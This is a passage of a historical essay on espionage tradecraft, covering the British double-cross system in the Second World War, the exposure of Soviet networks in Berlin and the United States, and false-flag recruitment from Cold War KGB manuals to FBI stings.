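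The message of 9 June was more important. He said that he had just conferred with his agents, and listed 75 divisions in Britain, when there were about 50. He argued that Patton's army group had not moved, so Normandy must be a diversion to draw German reserves away from Calais. He asked Madrid to send the message urgently to the High Command, and it reached Hitler's headquarters.

MI5 says the Germans believed the deception so completely that they kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions around Calais throughout July and August, and that Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to move divisions from there to Normandy. Four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill that the Germans had at one time intended to move certain divisions from Calais, but had either stopped them on the way or decided not to send them. MI5 could not tell which, even with decrypted messages.

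Historians disagree about how much of this was GARBO's doing. The timing supports his influence, because the Germans halted the 1st SS Panzer Division's move from Belgium towards Normandy on 10 June, just after his message reached Berlin. German intelligence summaries also used 62 of his reports during the deception. But Hitler had always thought Calais the most likely target, so GARBO was confirming what he already believed. The dummy craft, the radio traffic and the other agents also suggested Calais, so the effect of one message is hard to isolate. Allied bombing would have slowed any reinforcements. MI5's account also overstates how fixed the troops around Calais were, since the 1st SS Panzer Division was fighting near Caen by early July and the 116th Panzer Division left for Normandy later that month. GARBO probably helped to delay reinforcements in the first weeks, when delay mattered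 most, but MI5 claims more for him than that.

### Why the Germans went on believing

After June 1940, the Germans could not easily check on an agent by sending someone to Britain to meet him and come back. The people they did send were often told to contact an established agent, who was almost always already under British control. Karel Richter, who parachuted into England in May 1941, had come to pay one of these controlled agents, TATE. The British arrested Richter and later executed him. The Germans could compare one agent's reports with another's, but the Twenty Committee had already made sure that the reports agreed.

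The Abwehr officers best placed to doubt an agent also had the most to lose if he was exposed. Any officer could recruit and run an agent, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on how good that agent seemed. Masterman found that when Berlin grew suspicious of an agent, the strongest defender was always the agent's own handler. Handlers also wanted to find their agents themselves. They usually ignored promising candidates whom MI5 placed in their way, but clung to much worse agents they had found. Masterman noticed some of the same attachment in British case officers, who could become obsessed with the importance of their own cases.

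MI5 once tried to expose one of its own double agents by filling his messages with crude blunders. It hoped the Germans would conclude that the British ran double agents clumsily, and that Germany's other agents were therefore genuine, but the Germans kept trusting him. A false report rarely ruined an agent either, because there was usually an easier explanation than British control. When agents warned of an invasion of Norway that never came, the Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans or that an honest agent had mistaken dummy landing craft for real ones.

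A successful network also discouraged the Germans from building another. The official history of British intelligence, as MI5 reports it, concludes that the Abwehr in Spain had so much material from GARBO that it made no further attempt to put agents into Britain. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes the same effect in France in 1944 and 1945, where American and French officers ran captured German radio agents. The Germans thought they had enough agents behind Allied lines and mostly supported those they had. When they sent new agents, the Americans caught them through the controlled agents and decrypted messages.

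The French cases make it harder to attribute the British success to geography, since France was not an island. They also show that too much caution could cause problems. The committee that vetted material for Juan Frutos, a double agent in Cherbourg, refused so much of it that he had to keep explaining why he had not seen the ships in front of him. His messages became almost unmanageably long, although the Germans still praised him.

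### Reading the German replies

The British had a check that the Germans lacked. When GARBO radioed Madrid, the Abwehr there deciphered his report, re-enciphered it on an Enigma machine and sent it to Berlin. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read much of this traffic, so MI5 could see whether a report had gone to Berlin and what the Germans thought of it, and could adjust the next one. Masterman, who published before the government had acknowledged the codebreaking, refers only to "secret sources".

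The double agents helped the codebreakers in return. SNOW's German code was the basis of several others used by the Abwehr. A radio operator who listened to Hamburg's side of the SNOW traffic found that the station was also working with a ship off Norway. GARBO's messages were even more useful, because the codebreakers could compare his original text with the Enigma version.

The Germans running these agents could compare their reports with photographs or newspapers, but could not read what MI5 wrote about the agents. London had faced the same problem with its agents in the Netherlands, but it had also ignored the missing security checks.

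Greater suspicion would not have solved the Abwehr's problem. In 1943 Moscow decided that the genuine secrets it was getting from the Cambridge Five, a group of British officials who spied for the Soviet Union, were too good to be true. According to Andrew, it treated the five as part of a British deception until a few months before D-Day. Like the Abwehr, which trusted false agents, Moscow misjudged its spies because it could not see what the British knew.

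### Near failures

SNOW nearly wrecked the system before it had really started. In May 1940, he and BISCUIT sailed on a trawler to meet SNOW's German handler, Nikolaus Ritter, in the North Sea. BISCUIT was working for MI5, but SNOW somehow came to think that BISCUIT was a real German agent who would expose him, so he talked as if he were loyal to Germany too. This convinced BISCUIT that SNOW was about to betray him. When an aircraft gave the recognition signal two days early, BISCUIT had the lights put out, turned the boat round and kept SNOW under guard. Because there was fog on the night of the real appointment, SNOW could tell Ritter that they had missed each other in it.

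In early 1941, SNOW met Ritter in Lisbon and came back with £10,000. He said that Ritter had accused him of working for the British, and that he had admitted it. MI5 never established whether his account was true. It closed the case and detained him for the rest of the war. If Ritter had believed such a confession, he should also have doubted SUMMER, whom SNOW's people had supposedly sheltered, and TATE, who had trained with SUMMER. But the Germans trusted TATE until the end of the war and even naturalized him by radio so that he could receive the Iron Cross.

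In January 1941 the agent SUMMER half-strangled his only guard, tied a canoe to a motorcycle and set off for the east coast, hoping to paddle to Europe. The motorcycle broke down and the police caught him. MI5 concluded that someone had to watch each agent's moods every day.

Agents' families were also a risk. MI5 shut Pujol's wife out of a network she had helped to create. According to the National Archives, she told Harris over an anniversary dinner that she planned to blackmail the Germans, but took it back the same evening. Later in 1943, desperate to go home, she threatened to go to the Spanish embassy, and MI5 staged her husband's arrest to frighten her out of it.

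Nathalie Sergueiew, a Russian-born Frenchwoman whom MI5 called TREASURE, came closer to doing real damage. She was angry that MI5 had not brought her dog from Gibraltar, and blamed MI5 for its death. On a visit to Lisbon in March 1944, she agreed a security check with her German handler. She did not tell MI5 until May, and then would not say what it was. MI5 guarded against such tricks by changing the dating and wording of a new agent's first messages, in case either contained a warning. But Sergueiew already had the Germans' confidence, and with the landings only weeks away MI5 could not be sure what she had told them. Their traffic suggested that they still trusted her, so MI5 kept the channel open. After D-Day it dismissed her and had someone else transmit in her name.

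Johann Jebsen, an Abwehr officer, could have exposed far more. He had brought his friend Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav businessman, into German intelligence without knowing at first that Popov would work for the British as TRICYCLE. In 1943 Jebsen began working for the British too. He told them about German agents in Britain, and when those agents weren't arrested, he could guess that MI5 already controlled them. At the end of April 1944, the Germans seized him in Lisbon and took him to Berlin. MI5 stopped using Popov's network for the invasion deception and studied intercepted traffic for signs that Jebsen had talked, but found none, and GARBO carried on. Masterman complains, without giving a name, that the British lost a double agent of great value for D-Day because they pursued quick intelligence. He probably means this case. Jebsen apparently never gave the agents away. He disappeared from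 the Sachsenhausen concentration camp in early 1945.

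## Soviet couriers and cells in Berlin and the United States, 1941–1950

Soviet intelligence was less lucky with its networks in the 1940s than MI5 was with Jebsen. It sent the names and addresses of its Berlin agents by radio, and the Germans eventually read the messages. In the United States, a courier who had met too many Soviet sources went to the FBI. Soviet intelligence also sent one man to meet two atomic spies on the same weekend, and five years later he led the FBI from one to the other.

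### The Berlin addresses

The Germans called the Soviet networks in western Europe the *Rote Kapelle*, or Red Orchestra. The CIA's history *The Rote Kapelle* (1979) divides the Berlin branch into three groups. Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer at the Air Ministry, led one, and Arvid Harnack, an official at the Economics Ministry, led another. Their circles overlapped so much that they were in effect one network. The third consisted of Rudolf von Scheliha, a diplomat who sold political reports, and Ilse Stöbe, the journalist who passed them on. Moscow kept von Scheliha away from the other two groups.

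Until June 1941 the agents sent their information to Moscow through the Soviet embassy or trade delegation. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the diplomats left and the agents had to use radio. A Soviet officer known as Alexander Erdberg had given two transmitters to Hans Coppi, a young man with almost no training. The first was too weak, and Coppi burned out the second by plugging it into the wrong current. The call signs were also supposed to change with every transmission, so after a few failures the agents and Moscow no longer knew how to find each other. The detail about call signs comes from *The War in the Ether* (1952), a German account of the radio hunt printed in translation in the ASA Review, an American signals-intelligence journal.

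On 28 August 1941, Moscow radioed Stöbe's name and street address to its man in Brussels, Anatoly Gurevich (cover name Kent, called Victor Sukolov in older accounts). On 18 October it told him to find the writer Adam Kuckhoff in Berlin, use Kuckhoff to reach "Arvid" and "Choro", and get the transmitters working. "Arvid" was Harnack's real first name, and "Choro" was Schulze-Boysen. According to the CIA history, the October message included Schulze-Boysen's address.

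APuZ (1955), a supplement to the German weekly *Das Parlament*, describes a single message with three addresses, dated 28 August, but it has probably merged the two messages. The ASA Review account says that sending such a message broke the most basic rules of secrecy, and that only necessity can explain it. Moscow had nobody else who could reach Berlin quickly, and Kent needed the addresses to find the people he was to visit.

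The trip itself succeeded. Kent travelled on a Uruguayan passport and met Harnack and Schulze-Boysen in the Tiergarten, a Berlin park, while their wives kept watch. He supplied a new transmitter and arranged for Brussels to relay reports that Berlin could not send. He also gave a separate cipher for von Scheliha's material to Kurt Schulze, a postal driver who was training Coppi. Von Scheliha's reports now depended on a radio operator who also worked for the other groups.

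### How the Germans read the messages

German monitoring stations had picked up the Brussels transmitter within days of the invasion. They could not read its messages, but they kept them. On the night of 12 December 1941 the Germans raided the house and arrested the people running the station, though Kent escaped to France.

The cipher turned each message into digits and then added digits taken from the text of an agreed book, so the Germans needed to know which book. According to the ASA Review, the counterintelligence office in Brussels refused "for security reasons" to keep working with the radio specialists and soon gave up the house, and the library disappeared. Six weeks later the specialists received photographs of the captured papers, including a scrap on which somebody had begun to encipher a message.

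The digits on the scrap showed that the book was in French. The housekeeper, the only prisoner willing to talk, remembered eight or nine titles from the shelves. After about six weeks, the codebreakers recovered a short phrase containing the name Proctor. They bought the novels she had listed and found a character called Proctor in one.

According to APuZ, the Germans deciphered a message containing three names and addresses on 15 July 1942. The CIA history attributes the break to Johann Wenzel, a Soviet radio operator who revealed his codes after the Germans caught him in Brussels. But it dates his arrest to 30 July, so if both dates are right, he cannot have provided the first break. He may have enabled the Germans to read other messages, including the one about Stöbe.

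The Gestapo at first found it hard to believe that Moscow had sent such a message. It watched Schulze-Boysen and tapped his telephone, and might have continued if not for a coincidence described in the second part of *The War in the Ether*. A student working for the codebreakers had planned to go sailing with Schulze-Boysen one Saturday but had to work. He telephoned from a colleague's empty office and left that number with the maid. On Monday Schulze-Boysen called back and reached the colleague, who had deciphered the messages about him. The Germans assumed he was testing them and arrested him.

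The CIA history says that Horst Heilmann, who worked in the cipher section and supplied Schulze-Boysen with information, tried to warn him, but too late. It does not mention the sailing trip. It dates the arrest to 30 August, a Sunday, so either the date or the story of the Monday call is slightly wrong.

### The people caught in Berlin

The Gestapo arrested 118 people in the Berlin case. The ASA Review account reports about 60 executions, all in December 1942, but the CIA chronology lists 11 that month and 28 more in May and August 1943.

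Most members of the groups had been producing anti-Nazi propaganda, not spying. Schulze-Boysen did both without keeping them separate. APuZ describes him standing guard in uniform, pistol in hand, while young people put up posters at night, then drafting a message to Moscow about troop movements a few hours later. His friend Hugo Buschmann realized that Schulze-Boysen was reporting to Moscow only when Schulze-Boysen burst in one evening, worrying aloud whether his warning about an attack on a convoy had arrived in time. Herbert Gollnow, a Luftwaffe lieutenant, carelessly gave the Harnacks military secrets before he became a witting source. The Gestapo could follow any of these friendships to people who had never sent Moscow anything.

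Stöbe had been much more careful. *Ilse Stöbe (1911–1942)* (Scherstjanoi, 2013), a historian's report for the German Foreign Office, identifies only eight people known to have been aware of her spying. None belonged to the Harnack and Schulze-Boysen circle, and there is no record of anyone in that circle mentioning her, in custody or after the war. The CIA history describes some contact between her and the circle as probable, but Scherstjanoi had more evidence on Stöbe. The people around her seem to have kept her secret, but Moscow gave it away by radioing her address.

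The Gestapo arrested Stöbe in September and put a female employee in her flat to impersonate her. Moscow did not know this, and in October it parachuted in a courier, Heinrich Koenen, because von Scheliha had become reluctant to help. Koenen carried a copy of a receipt for $6,500 that von Scheliha had signed in 1938, to use for blackmail if persuasion failed. When he went to see Stöbe, the Gestapo arrested him with the receipt. They arrested von Scheliha three days later.

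*Supplement to notes on the Espionage Organization "Rote Kapelle"*, from the CIA's file on the Gestapo officer Horst Kopkow, states that the Germans could get into the Berlin organization only through its Belgian branch. They then used captured radios to deceive Moscow, as Giskes was deceiving London. They caught Kent in Marseille that autumn and sent reports in his name. Some of these reports came from a former Latvian general who ran a spy ring against Germany. Intermediaries had told him he was working for the French Resistance, and he did not know that the Germans were paying for the ring.

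### Golos and Bentley

Jacob Golos, a veteran of the American Communist Party, ran a New York travel agency and collected government information for Soviet intelligence, mostly from Party members. Elizabeth Bentley met him on 15 October 1938, according to Spartacus Educational's *Elizabeth Bentley*, and became his courier and lover. She later testified that she thought she was helping the Party, and that about two years passed before she knew he worked for Soviet intelligence.

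From 1941 Bentley travelled regularly to Washington to collect material from a group led by Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, a government economist. Members brought documents to his house, where a friend photographed them in the basement, and she took the film to New York in her knitting bag. She also met other sources separately. Golen (2024), in *Elizabeth Bentley*, warns that her memoir is full of falsehoods, so other evidence is preferable where it exists.

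The two main collections are the Venona decrypts and Alexander Vassiliev's notebooks. Venona was an American project that was able to decipher part of the Soviet cable traffic of the 1940s because the Soviets had used some of their cipher pages twice when each was meant to be used once. Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied and summarized KGB files in his notebooks in the 1990s. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) matches the cover names in both collections to real people where possible.

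A cover name shows that Soviet officers counted someone as a contact or source, but not that the person knew this. *"Gorsky's List" (I)*, a commentary on a website about the accused spy Alger Hiss, quotes the FBI agent Robert Lamphere as saying that even Bentley knew only the name Helen, which she used with other agents, and not the name in the cables to Moscow. To find out what a source knew, we need a record of something the source said or did.

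Such a record exists for Silvermaster. In November 1944 the New York station reported that he was very pleased with a Soviet award and called his work for "us" the one good thing he had done in his life. Harry Dexter White, a senior Treasury official who supplied information to Silvermaster, also appears to have known of the Soviet connection. An August 1944 cable reports that he and a Soviet contact discussed how to meet safely, including by having short talks in White's car. White denied being a spy, and his defenders argue that he saw such meetings as diplomacy, but even on that reading he knew he was talking to a Soviet representative.

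William Remington, an economist at the War Production Board, is a more doubtful case. Bentley said he believed the information he gave her was for the Party. Remington said he had taken her for a researcher working with journalists, and that nothing he gave her was secret. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the verdict did not settle whether he knew the information was going to Moscow.

Victor Perlo, another government economist, led a second Washington group. Earl Browder, the head of the American Communist Party, put the group in touch with Bentley in 1944. Bentley said Perlo asked her whether "Uncle Joe", meaning Stalin, was getting the material. Her word is weaker evidence than a cable, and Perlo's question doesn't establish what the rest of his group knew. There is no good evidence either way on whether several lesser sources knew where their material was going.

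Golos hardly needed a cover story, because his sources already belonged to the Party or sympathized with it, and he was well known in it. If one of them assumed that his reports went no further than Browder, Golos only had to let him go on believing it. But a source who thought he was doing Party work had little reason to hide it from other Party members, and in Washington many of the sources knew one another.

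### Why Soviet officers wanted to split the network

Soviet officers wanted to take over the sources and divide them into smaller groups. In 1940 Golos had pleaded guilty to failing to register as the agent of a foreign government, so the FBI knew who he was, and that put all the sources at risk. He was also in poor health. He and Bentley could identify nearly everyone, and the members of the larger groups could identify one another.

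Golos refused for as long as he could to hand his sources over to Russian officers. He had recruited many of them or had known them for years, and he thought the officers would not understand American Communists and would drive them away. He may have been right, since most of the sources were unpaid and worked out of conviction. He also had a personal reason to keep them, because he was ill and would have been left with only his travel agency.

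When Golos died in November 1943, Bentley took his place and made the same arguments. Browder at first supported her, but in 1944 he agreed to hand over the Silvermaster group, and by the end of the year she had lost the other sources too. Soviet intelligence now had the separate groups it wanted, but Bentley still remembered everyone she had met. She was also lonely, drinking heavily and afraid of her new Soviet handlers.

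Bentley first approached the FBI in August 1945 and began to talk freely in November. The Nuclear Museum's *Elizabeth Bentley* counts 41 Soviet spies and sources in her deposition. Other accounts say she named more than 80 people, or nearly 150 across all her interviews, presumably because these counts include people she had only heard about. Soviet intelligence later drew up a list of its exposed agents in America, which Vassiliev copied and History News Network reproduces. The list groups Bentley's former contacts under her cover name and Golos's, and describes her as a traitor since 1945.

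Her defection ended the network, but she had brought no documents, and the government never charged any of her Washington sources with espionage. The FBI told British intelligence about the defection, and Kim Philby, one of the Cambridge Five, passed the news from there to Moscow. Before the end of November, Moscow had ordered its officers to break off contact with the people she knew. The FBI followed her former sources and saw almost nothing. According to the CIA's *Venona* (1996), the public learned of her story only in the summer of 1948, when she repeated it before Congress. The decrypted cables were by then beginning to support her, but the government would not reveal them in court.

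### Harry Gold in New Mexico

One of the people Bentley named was Abraham Brothman, a chemical engineer whom Golos had transferred from her to another courier. When the FBI questioned Brothman in 1947, he mentioned that courier, a Philadelphia chemist named Harry Gold. The two men agreed on an innocent story and a grand jury did not indict them, but the FBI now had Gold's name in its files.

Gold had been passing industrial secrets to the Soviets since the 1930s. In 1944 he became the cutout for Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to New York with the British team working on the atomic bomb. Fuchs knew him only as Raymond. When Fuchs moved to the laboratory at Los Alamos, they arranged to meet in Santa Fe in June 1945.

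David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, belonged to a different network. Julius Rosenberg, an engineer married to Greenglass's sister Ethel, had recruited him through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. A woman was supposed to collect Greenglass's material but could not go. At the Rosenberg trial in 1951, Gold testified that his Soviet handler, Anatoli Yakovlev, told him to visit Greenglass on the trip to meet Fuchs. Gold said he objected that the extra errand would endanger the meeting with Fuchs, and that Yakovlev told him it was an order.

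Gold met Fuchs in Santa Fe on 2 June and took a packet of papers from him. He then went to Albuquerque, where the Greenglasses were renting a flat, but they were out and he had to stay the night. The next morning he showed them a piece of a Jell-O box that matched one Rosenberg had given Ruth. He collected Greenglass's notes that afternoon and gave him $500.

Yakovlev had understandable reasons for sending Gold to meet both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip. New Mexico was far from New York, a stranger might attract attention near a secret laboratory, and one journey was less risky than two. He also didn't have to find another reliable courier. But Fuchs and Greenglass had been safe from each other because neither knew that the other was spying. Once Gold had met both men, anyone who caught Fuchs and traced his courier could also find Greenglass, who could identify his brother-in-law, Julius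 Rosenberg.

### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

In 1949 American codebreakers read enough of a 1944 cable to recognize a scientific paper that Fuchs had written. Fuchs confessed in England in January 1950, but he did not know Raymond's real name. The FBI worked from Fuchs's description of him and from its own files, including the one on Brothman. In May agents searched Gold's bedroom and found a map of Santa Fe, though he had told them he had never been west of the Mississippi. Gold confessed, and at about the same time Fuchs identified him from photographs and film.

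Gold then told the FBI about a soldier in Albuquerque. He could not remember the soldier's name, but he recalled the man's wife and where the couple lived. He picked out the house and a photograph of Greenglass. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and named Julius Rosenberg. The FBI arrested Rosenberg on 17 July and Ethel on 11 August.

Rosenberg seems to have understood before the FBI did that one courier linked Greenglass to Fuchs. Greenglass testified that after Fuchs's arrest, Rosenberg warned him that the man who had come to Albuquerque had also been Fuchs's contact, and urged him to leave the country. Greenglass later admitted lying about Ethel's role, so his testimony calls for caution, but this part fits the events. Greenglass took the money for the journey but did not leave.

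The identifications stopped at Julius Rosenberg, who refused to name anyone. He and his wife, Ethel, died in the electric chair in 1953. Two engineers from his network, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, escaped to the Soviet bloc.

The FBI might have reached the Rosenbergs without Gold. The decrypted cables mentioned an agent with a wife called Ethel, and a couple connected with Los Alamos whom investigators could eventually have identified. But decrypted cables alone were not enough to bring charges. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, was also passing secrets to the Soviets, through other couriers. The cables identified him in 1950, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. Gold had never met Hall and so could not testify against him, and neither Hall nor his couriers confessed. Hall was never charged.

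### What the networks delivered first

These networks arguably served their purpose before they fell. Von Scheliha sold reports for about five years. The Harnack and Schulze-Boysen groups lasted only 14 months after the invasion, but APuZ credits the Berlin organization with hundreds of reports, including some on German plans to attack in the Caucasus in 1942 and to surround Leningrad instead of occupying it. Golos and Bentley supplied Moscow with Washington documents for most of the war. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, five months before Fuchs confessed.

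The objection is a good one for the atomic spies. Moscow had the papers from Los Alamos in 1945, and the arrests in 1950 could not undo that. By using Gold twice, Yakovlev got the material sooner and exposed agents who had mostly finished their work. A service that wants only one delivery may reasonably accept that risk, whatever the consequences for the agents.

This defence is weaker for the other two networks, which Moscow still needed. The Germans broke up the Berlin groups during the battle of Stalingrad, when information from the Air Ministry would have been especially valuable. After Bentley defected, Soviet intelligence lost most of its Washington sources just as the United States was becoming its main opponent.

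The most productive sources, including Schulze-Boysen, Silvermaster and Fuchs, knew that they were helping Moscow and took risks willingly, so ignorance among members does not explain why these networks lasted. Some also stayed free because the other side could not yet read messages it had already collected. The Germans held the message with Stöbe's address for about a year before they could read it, and the Americans held the cable about Fuchs's paper for five.

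## Agents recruited under a false flag, from the Cold War to 2021

Later Soviet officers rarely found willing helpers like Silvermaster, Schulze-Boysen and Fuchs, especially among Americans. But an official who would never have helped the Soviet Union might help an ally, a political cause or a company that paid well, so some recruiters used a false flag, claiming to represent one of these.

### The KGB's advice to its officers

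The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018) summarizes a secret 1988 KGB survey that explains why the service wanted more false-flag recruitment in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. According to the survey, American staff there had strict instructions to avoid Soviet citizens outside official business, and many refused contact even if they had nothing against the Soviet Union. The survey recommends working through a "recruiter agent", often a citizen of a third country, who knows that he serves the KGB and hides this from the target.

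The flag should fit the recruiter's real life so that he can talk about it confidently. A manager at a large French company could claim that his company wants the information. A Palestinian employee of an American office might respond to an approach made in the name of a Palestinian organization. Europeans were better than Arabs at recruiting Americans, who tended to feel superior to the local population. For secretaries and typists, the survey suggests using banks, oil companies and other businesses as flags, and advises recruiters to exploit loneliness and money worries.

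Recruiting in the name of the local security service worked best, because local employees felt they could hardly refuse. In one case the KGB recruited "M", a counterintelligence officer in the host country, and had him recruit "K", a technician at the American consulate, supposedly for M's own service. K helped with a technical operation, probably the planting of listening devices. The Americans found the hiding places but could not connect them with the Soviets, and K never gave M away because he feared the local authorities. If K had checked on M, he would have found that M really was a counterintelligence officer. Recruiters still use fear of the authorities, and in the Russia–Ukraine war some have told recruits that the work was for Interpol or the FSB, Russia's security service.

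The recruiters were the weak point. One could not bring himself to ask his target to spy. Another, out of male pride, falsely reported an affair with an American secretary, and the KGB learned the truth only after she had lost interest in him. The KGB ran tests on a third, "B", such as sending him containers that would show whether he had opened them. Two years after he left the country, it obtained documents proving that the local service had planted him from the start. Finding a suitable recruiter took two or three years, and it took more time for him to become useful. Recruiter agents brought in only 15 per cent of the network's agents in 1980–1983, and officers used false flags very rarely, according to the survey.

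### The Austrian adviser

An earlier KGB manual, from 1965, describes a whole false-flag recruitment. *Summaries of Newly Obtained KGB Training Manuals* (Weiss, 2019) identifies the target, whom the manual calls Hans Adolf Baumgarten, as a foreign affairs adviser to the Austrian president. He had already refused the KGB's offer of money, saying that he respected the Soviet Union but did not love it. An officer reviewing the failure noticed that Baumgarten's father came from Bavaria and that Baumgarten himself liked Germany. Baumgarten despised Hitler but wanted Austria to join democratic West Germany, so the KGB decided to recruit him in West Germany's name.

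The recruiter, "Safo", was a Soviet agent who had penetrated the Abwehr during the war and later joined the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. He worked as a journalist in Austria. Safo took a former colleague of Baumgarten's on a skiing holiday without mentioning that Baumgarten would be there. The colleague introduced them, as Safo had expected. Safo then used Baumgarten's inside knowledge in newspaper articles and gave him part of the fee. When Safo asked him to spy for West Germany, Baumgarten was angry that the newspaper work had been a way of drawing him in. He accepted after Safo offered him half his official salary and, if necessary, a new home in West Germany.

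Safo really did belong to the BND, so the false flag would have been hard to expose. But his membership also caused trouble when the BND ordered him to recruit Baumgarten for itself. To put the BND off, Safo asked Baumgarten whether he would have worked for the Gestapo during the war, recorded his indignant refusal, and edited the tape so that Baumgarten seemed to be refusing the BND.

The false flag also limited what Safo could ask for. The Interpreter's *How a Soviet Triple Agent Recruited New Spies in the West* (2020) explains that an agent of West Germany would expect questions about Austria's relations with the Soviet bloc, which Moscow had little need to ask, while the KGB wanted to know about Austria's dealings with the West. For months Safo pretended to be losing faith in West Germany, which weakened Baumgarten's confidence but did not convert him. Once the KGB had enough evidence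 to blackmail Baumgarten, it dropped the deception, played him the recordings and forced him to work knowingly for the Soviet Union.

All the names are false, so nobody outside the Russian services can check the story. A former FSB officer who defected to the United States told The Interpreter that the manual was genuine and still in use. The KGB wrote it for trainees, not for the public, which makes pure invention unlikely. But instructors choose cases that worked, and the manual's account of this Austrian case is probably tidier than the actual events.

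### Ethel Gee and the American commander

The best-documented false flag of the period comes from the Portland spy ring, which passed British naval secrets to Moscow. Harry Houghton, a clerk to the British naval attaché in Warsaw, began spying for Polish intelligence in 1951. MI5's *Cold War surveillance post* says he probably made the first contact himself. After the attaché's office sent him home, he found work at the Underwater Detection Establishment at Portland, on the south coast, and the Poles handed him over to the KGB. His eventual handler, Konon Molody, was a KGB "illegal", an officer who lived abroad under a false identity without diplomatic protection. Molody posed as a Canadian businessman named Gordon Lonsdale.

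In 1956 Houghton moved to a job that gave him less access to secrets. Ethel Gee, a clerk with whom he was having an affair, had better access than he had ever had. Houghton introduced Molody to her as Commander Alexander Johnson of the US Navy. By Houghton's account after his arrest, reported in Time's *Secrets of the Deep*, Johnson worked for the American naval attaché and wanted to know whether the British were acting on information the United States had given them. The request made copying secret papers sound like checking up on an ally.

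Gee told the court that she had believed it and had not thought she was doing anything criminal. This is at least possible, since she had met Johnson through a man she loved, and letters she wrote to Houghton from prison support her claim that she acted out of affection for him. MI5 had trained watchers following Molody, yet *Security Service file release November 2017* (Andrew, 2017) reports that the agency could not at first tell whether he was working for the Russians or the Poles.

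Other evidence makes her look less innocent. According to MI5, she and Houghton lived off the proceeds of spying for many years. Police who raided her home found a list of secret pamphlet numbers. In The Press' *London Spy Trial* (1961), she explains that she had used the back of it for shopping, and had taken notes on an oscillator and a hydroplane because a customer was being difficult. If she thought she was helping the Americans, she had less reason to invent explanations for her notes. MI5's watchers saw her with Houghton and Molody near the Old Vic theatre in London in July 1960. Osprey Publishing's *Extract from Traitor*, an account based on the prosecution case, says all three seemed to know one another well, so she had probably had time to wonder about Molody.

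Houghton made the same claim about Commander Johnson, but it is much weaker coming from him because he had already spied for the Poles in Warsaw. He also undermined it by testifying, as The Press' *Echoes Of Petrov Case In Spy Trial* (1961) reports, that a Pole had asked him for naval information in 1957 and threatened him with the fate of Trotsky, whom a Soviet agent had murdered in Mexico.

The jury convicted both, but the charge concerned information that might be useful to an enemy, so the verdict does not show which country Gee thought she was helping. Andrew (2019), in *Security Service file release September 2019*, calls them both "mercenary agents". That is a fair description of Houghton, but Gee could have been wrong about who was paying her. She probably knew she was breaking the rules and may well have thought the secrets were going to Washington.

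Her mistake did not protect the ring. In April 1960 Michał Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer secretly working for the CIA, reported that the Poles had recruited someone in the naval attaché's office in about 1951 and passed him to the KGB. MI5 quickly settled on Houghton. It could have caught him sooner, because his wife had told the Admiralty in the mid-1950s that he was giving away secrets, but the Admiralty suggested that she was just jealous and disgruntled, and nobody investigated.

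MI5 followed Houghton and found Gee and Molody. In August, its watchers sat near Houghton and Molody in a café and heard them arrange future meetings. MI5 then followed Molody to a bungalow in Ruislip, the home of Morris and Lona Cohen, American communists who ran the radio link to Moscow and posed as booksellers. Lona had once been a courier for Theodore Hall, the Los Alamos physicist whom the FBI could not charge. Police arrested all five in January 1961. Molody got 25 years, the Cohens 20, and Houghton and Gee 15.

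### Stories told by retired spymasters

In his memoir, *Man Without a Face* (1997), Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service for more than 30 years, describes a woman who believed she was working for Denmark. He calls her Margarete and says she worked at a NATO headquarters in France. An East German theatre director courted her while posing as a Danish journalist, then told her he belonged to Danish military intelligence. Denmark was in NATO, so she could think the secrets she passed on were staying within the alliance.

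Margarete was a devout Catholic and wanted to confess what she was doing. Wolf says his service arranged for her to do so at a church in Denmark, where an East German officer dressed as a priest heard her confession and absolved her. In Wolf's telling, she found the spying acceptable because she thought it was for Denmark, but she did it for the theatre director. When he had to withdraw, she was willing to report to someone else for a while, but soon lost interest.

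West German courts convicted a number of secretaries whom East German agents had romanced, so the method is well established. The story of the false priest is less certain, because Wolf's service destroyed most of its files in 1990, he does not give Margarete's full name, and he was writing a memoir for Western readers who would enjoy such a story.

Yuri Drozdov, who ran the KGB's illegals, claimed a greater success against the BND. *Operation Scorpion* (2015), Espionage History Archive's translation of a 1995 article in the German magazine Focus, says that in 1970 a KGB man calling himself Hans Puschke befriended Heidrun Hofer, a BND secretary and the daughter of a German army captain. Puschke said he belonged to a group of former wartime officers planning a right-wing organization in Germany. Hofer gave him secret documents, including NATO plans, and information about colleagues who might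 be sympathetic.

One of these colleagues, Drozdov says, was a BND officer whose father had been a senior officer in the wartime army. In 1972 Drozdov met him in Innsbruck, posing as a Baron von Höhenstein who had just returned from exile in South America. The officer was apparently proud to join the conspirators and became agent D-104.

A defector's tip led to Hofer's arrest in December 1976, and during her interrogation she jumped from a sixth-floor window. The BND thought East Germany had been running her. Drozdov claims that her whole purpose was to protect D-104, whom the BND never found. He says that D-104 had long since realized whom he was really working for, and that the KGB told him nothing would happen to him if he kept quiet.

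Unlike Hofer's case, D-104's depends on Drozdov's account. The BND began looking for D-104 only after Focus asked about Drozdov's book. A former CIA officer suggested to the magazine that Drozdov might be trying to embarrass the BND or destroy someone in it. Calling Hofer a decoy also presents an agent's exposure as part of a successful plan. If the story is true, D-104, like Baumgarten, could not report the deception without admitting that he had spied.

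### What the FBI's targets checked

The FBI has used false flags to catch people who had spied or seemed willing to, and its cases leave public affidavits and plea agreements. These records show how a target who becomes suspicious tries to find out who is recruiting him. But prosecutors wrote most of them, and a target who saw through the deception would rarely appear in them.

Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, sold secrets to the KGB between 1987 and 1992. His first contact was an official at the Soviet mission to the United Nations, who later agreed to help the FBI. In August 1995 this man came to Pitts's home in Virginia and said that a visitor from Moscow wanted to see him. Pitts met the visitor, who worked for the FBI. Over the next 16 months Pitts handed over FBI documents and accepted $65,000 from officers posing as Russians.

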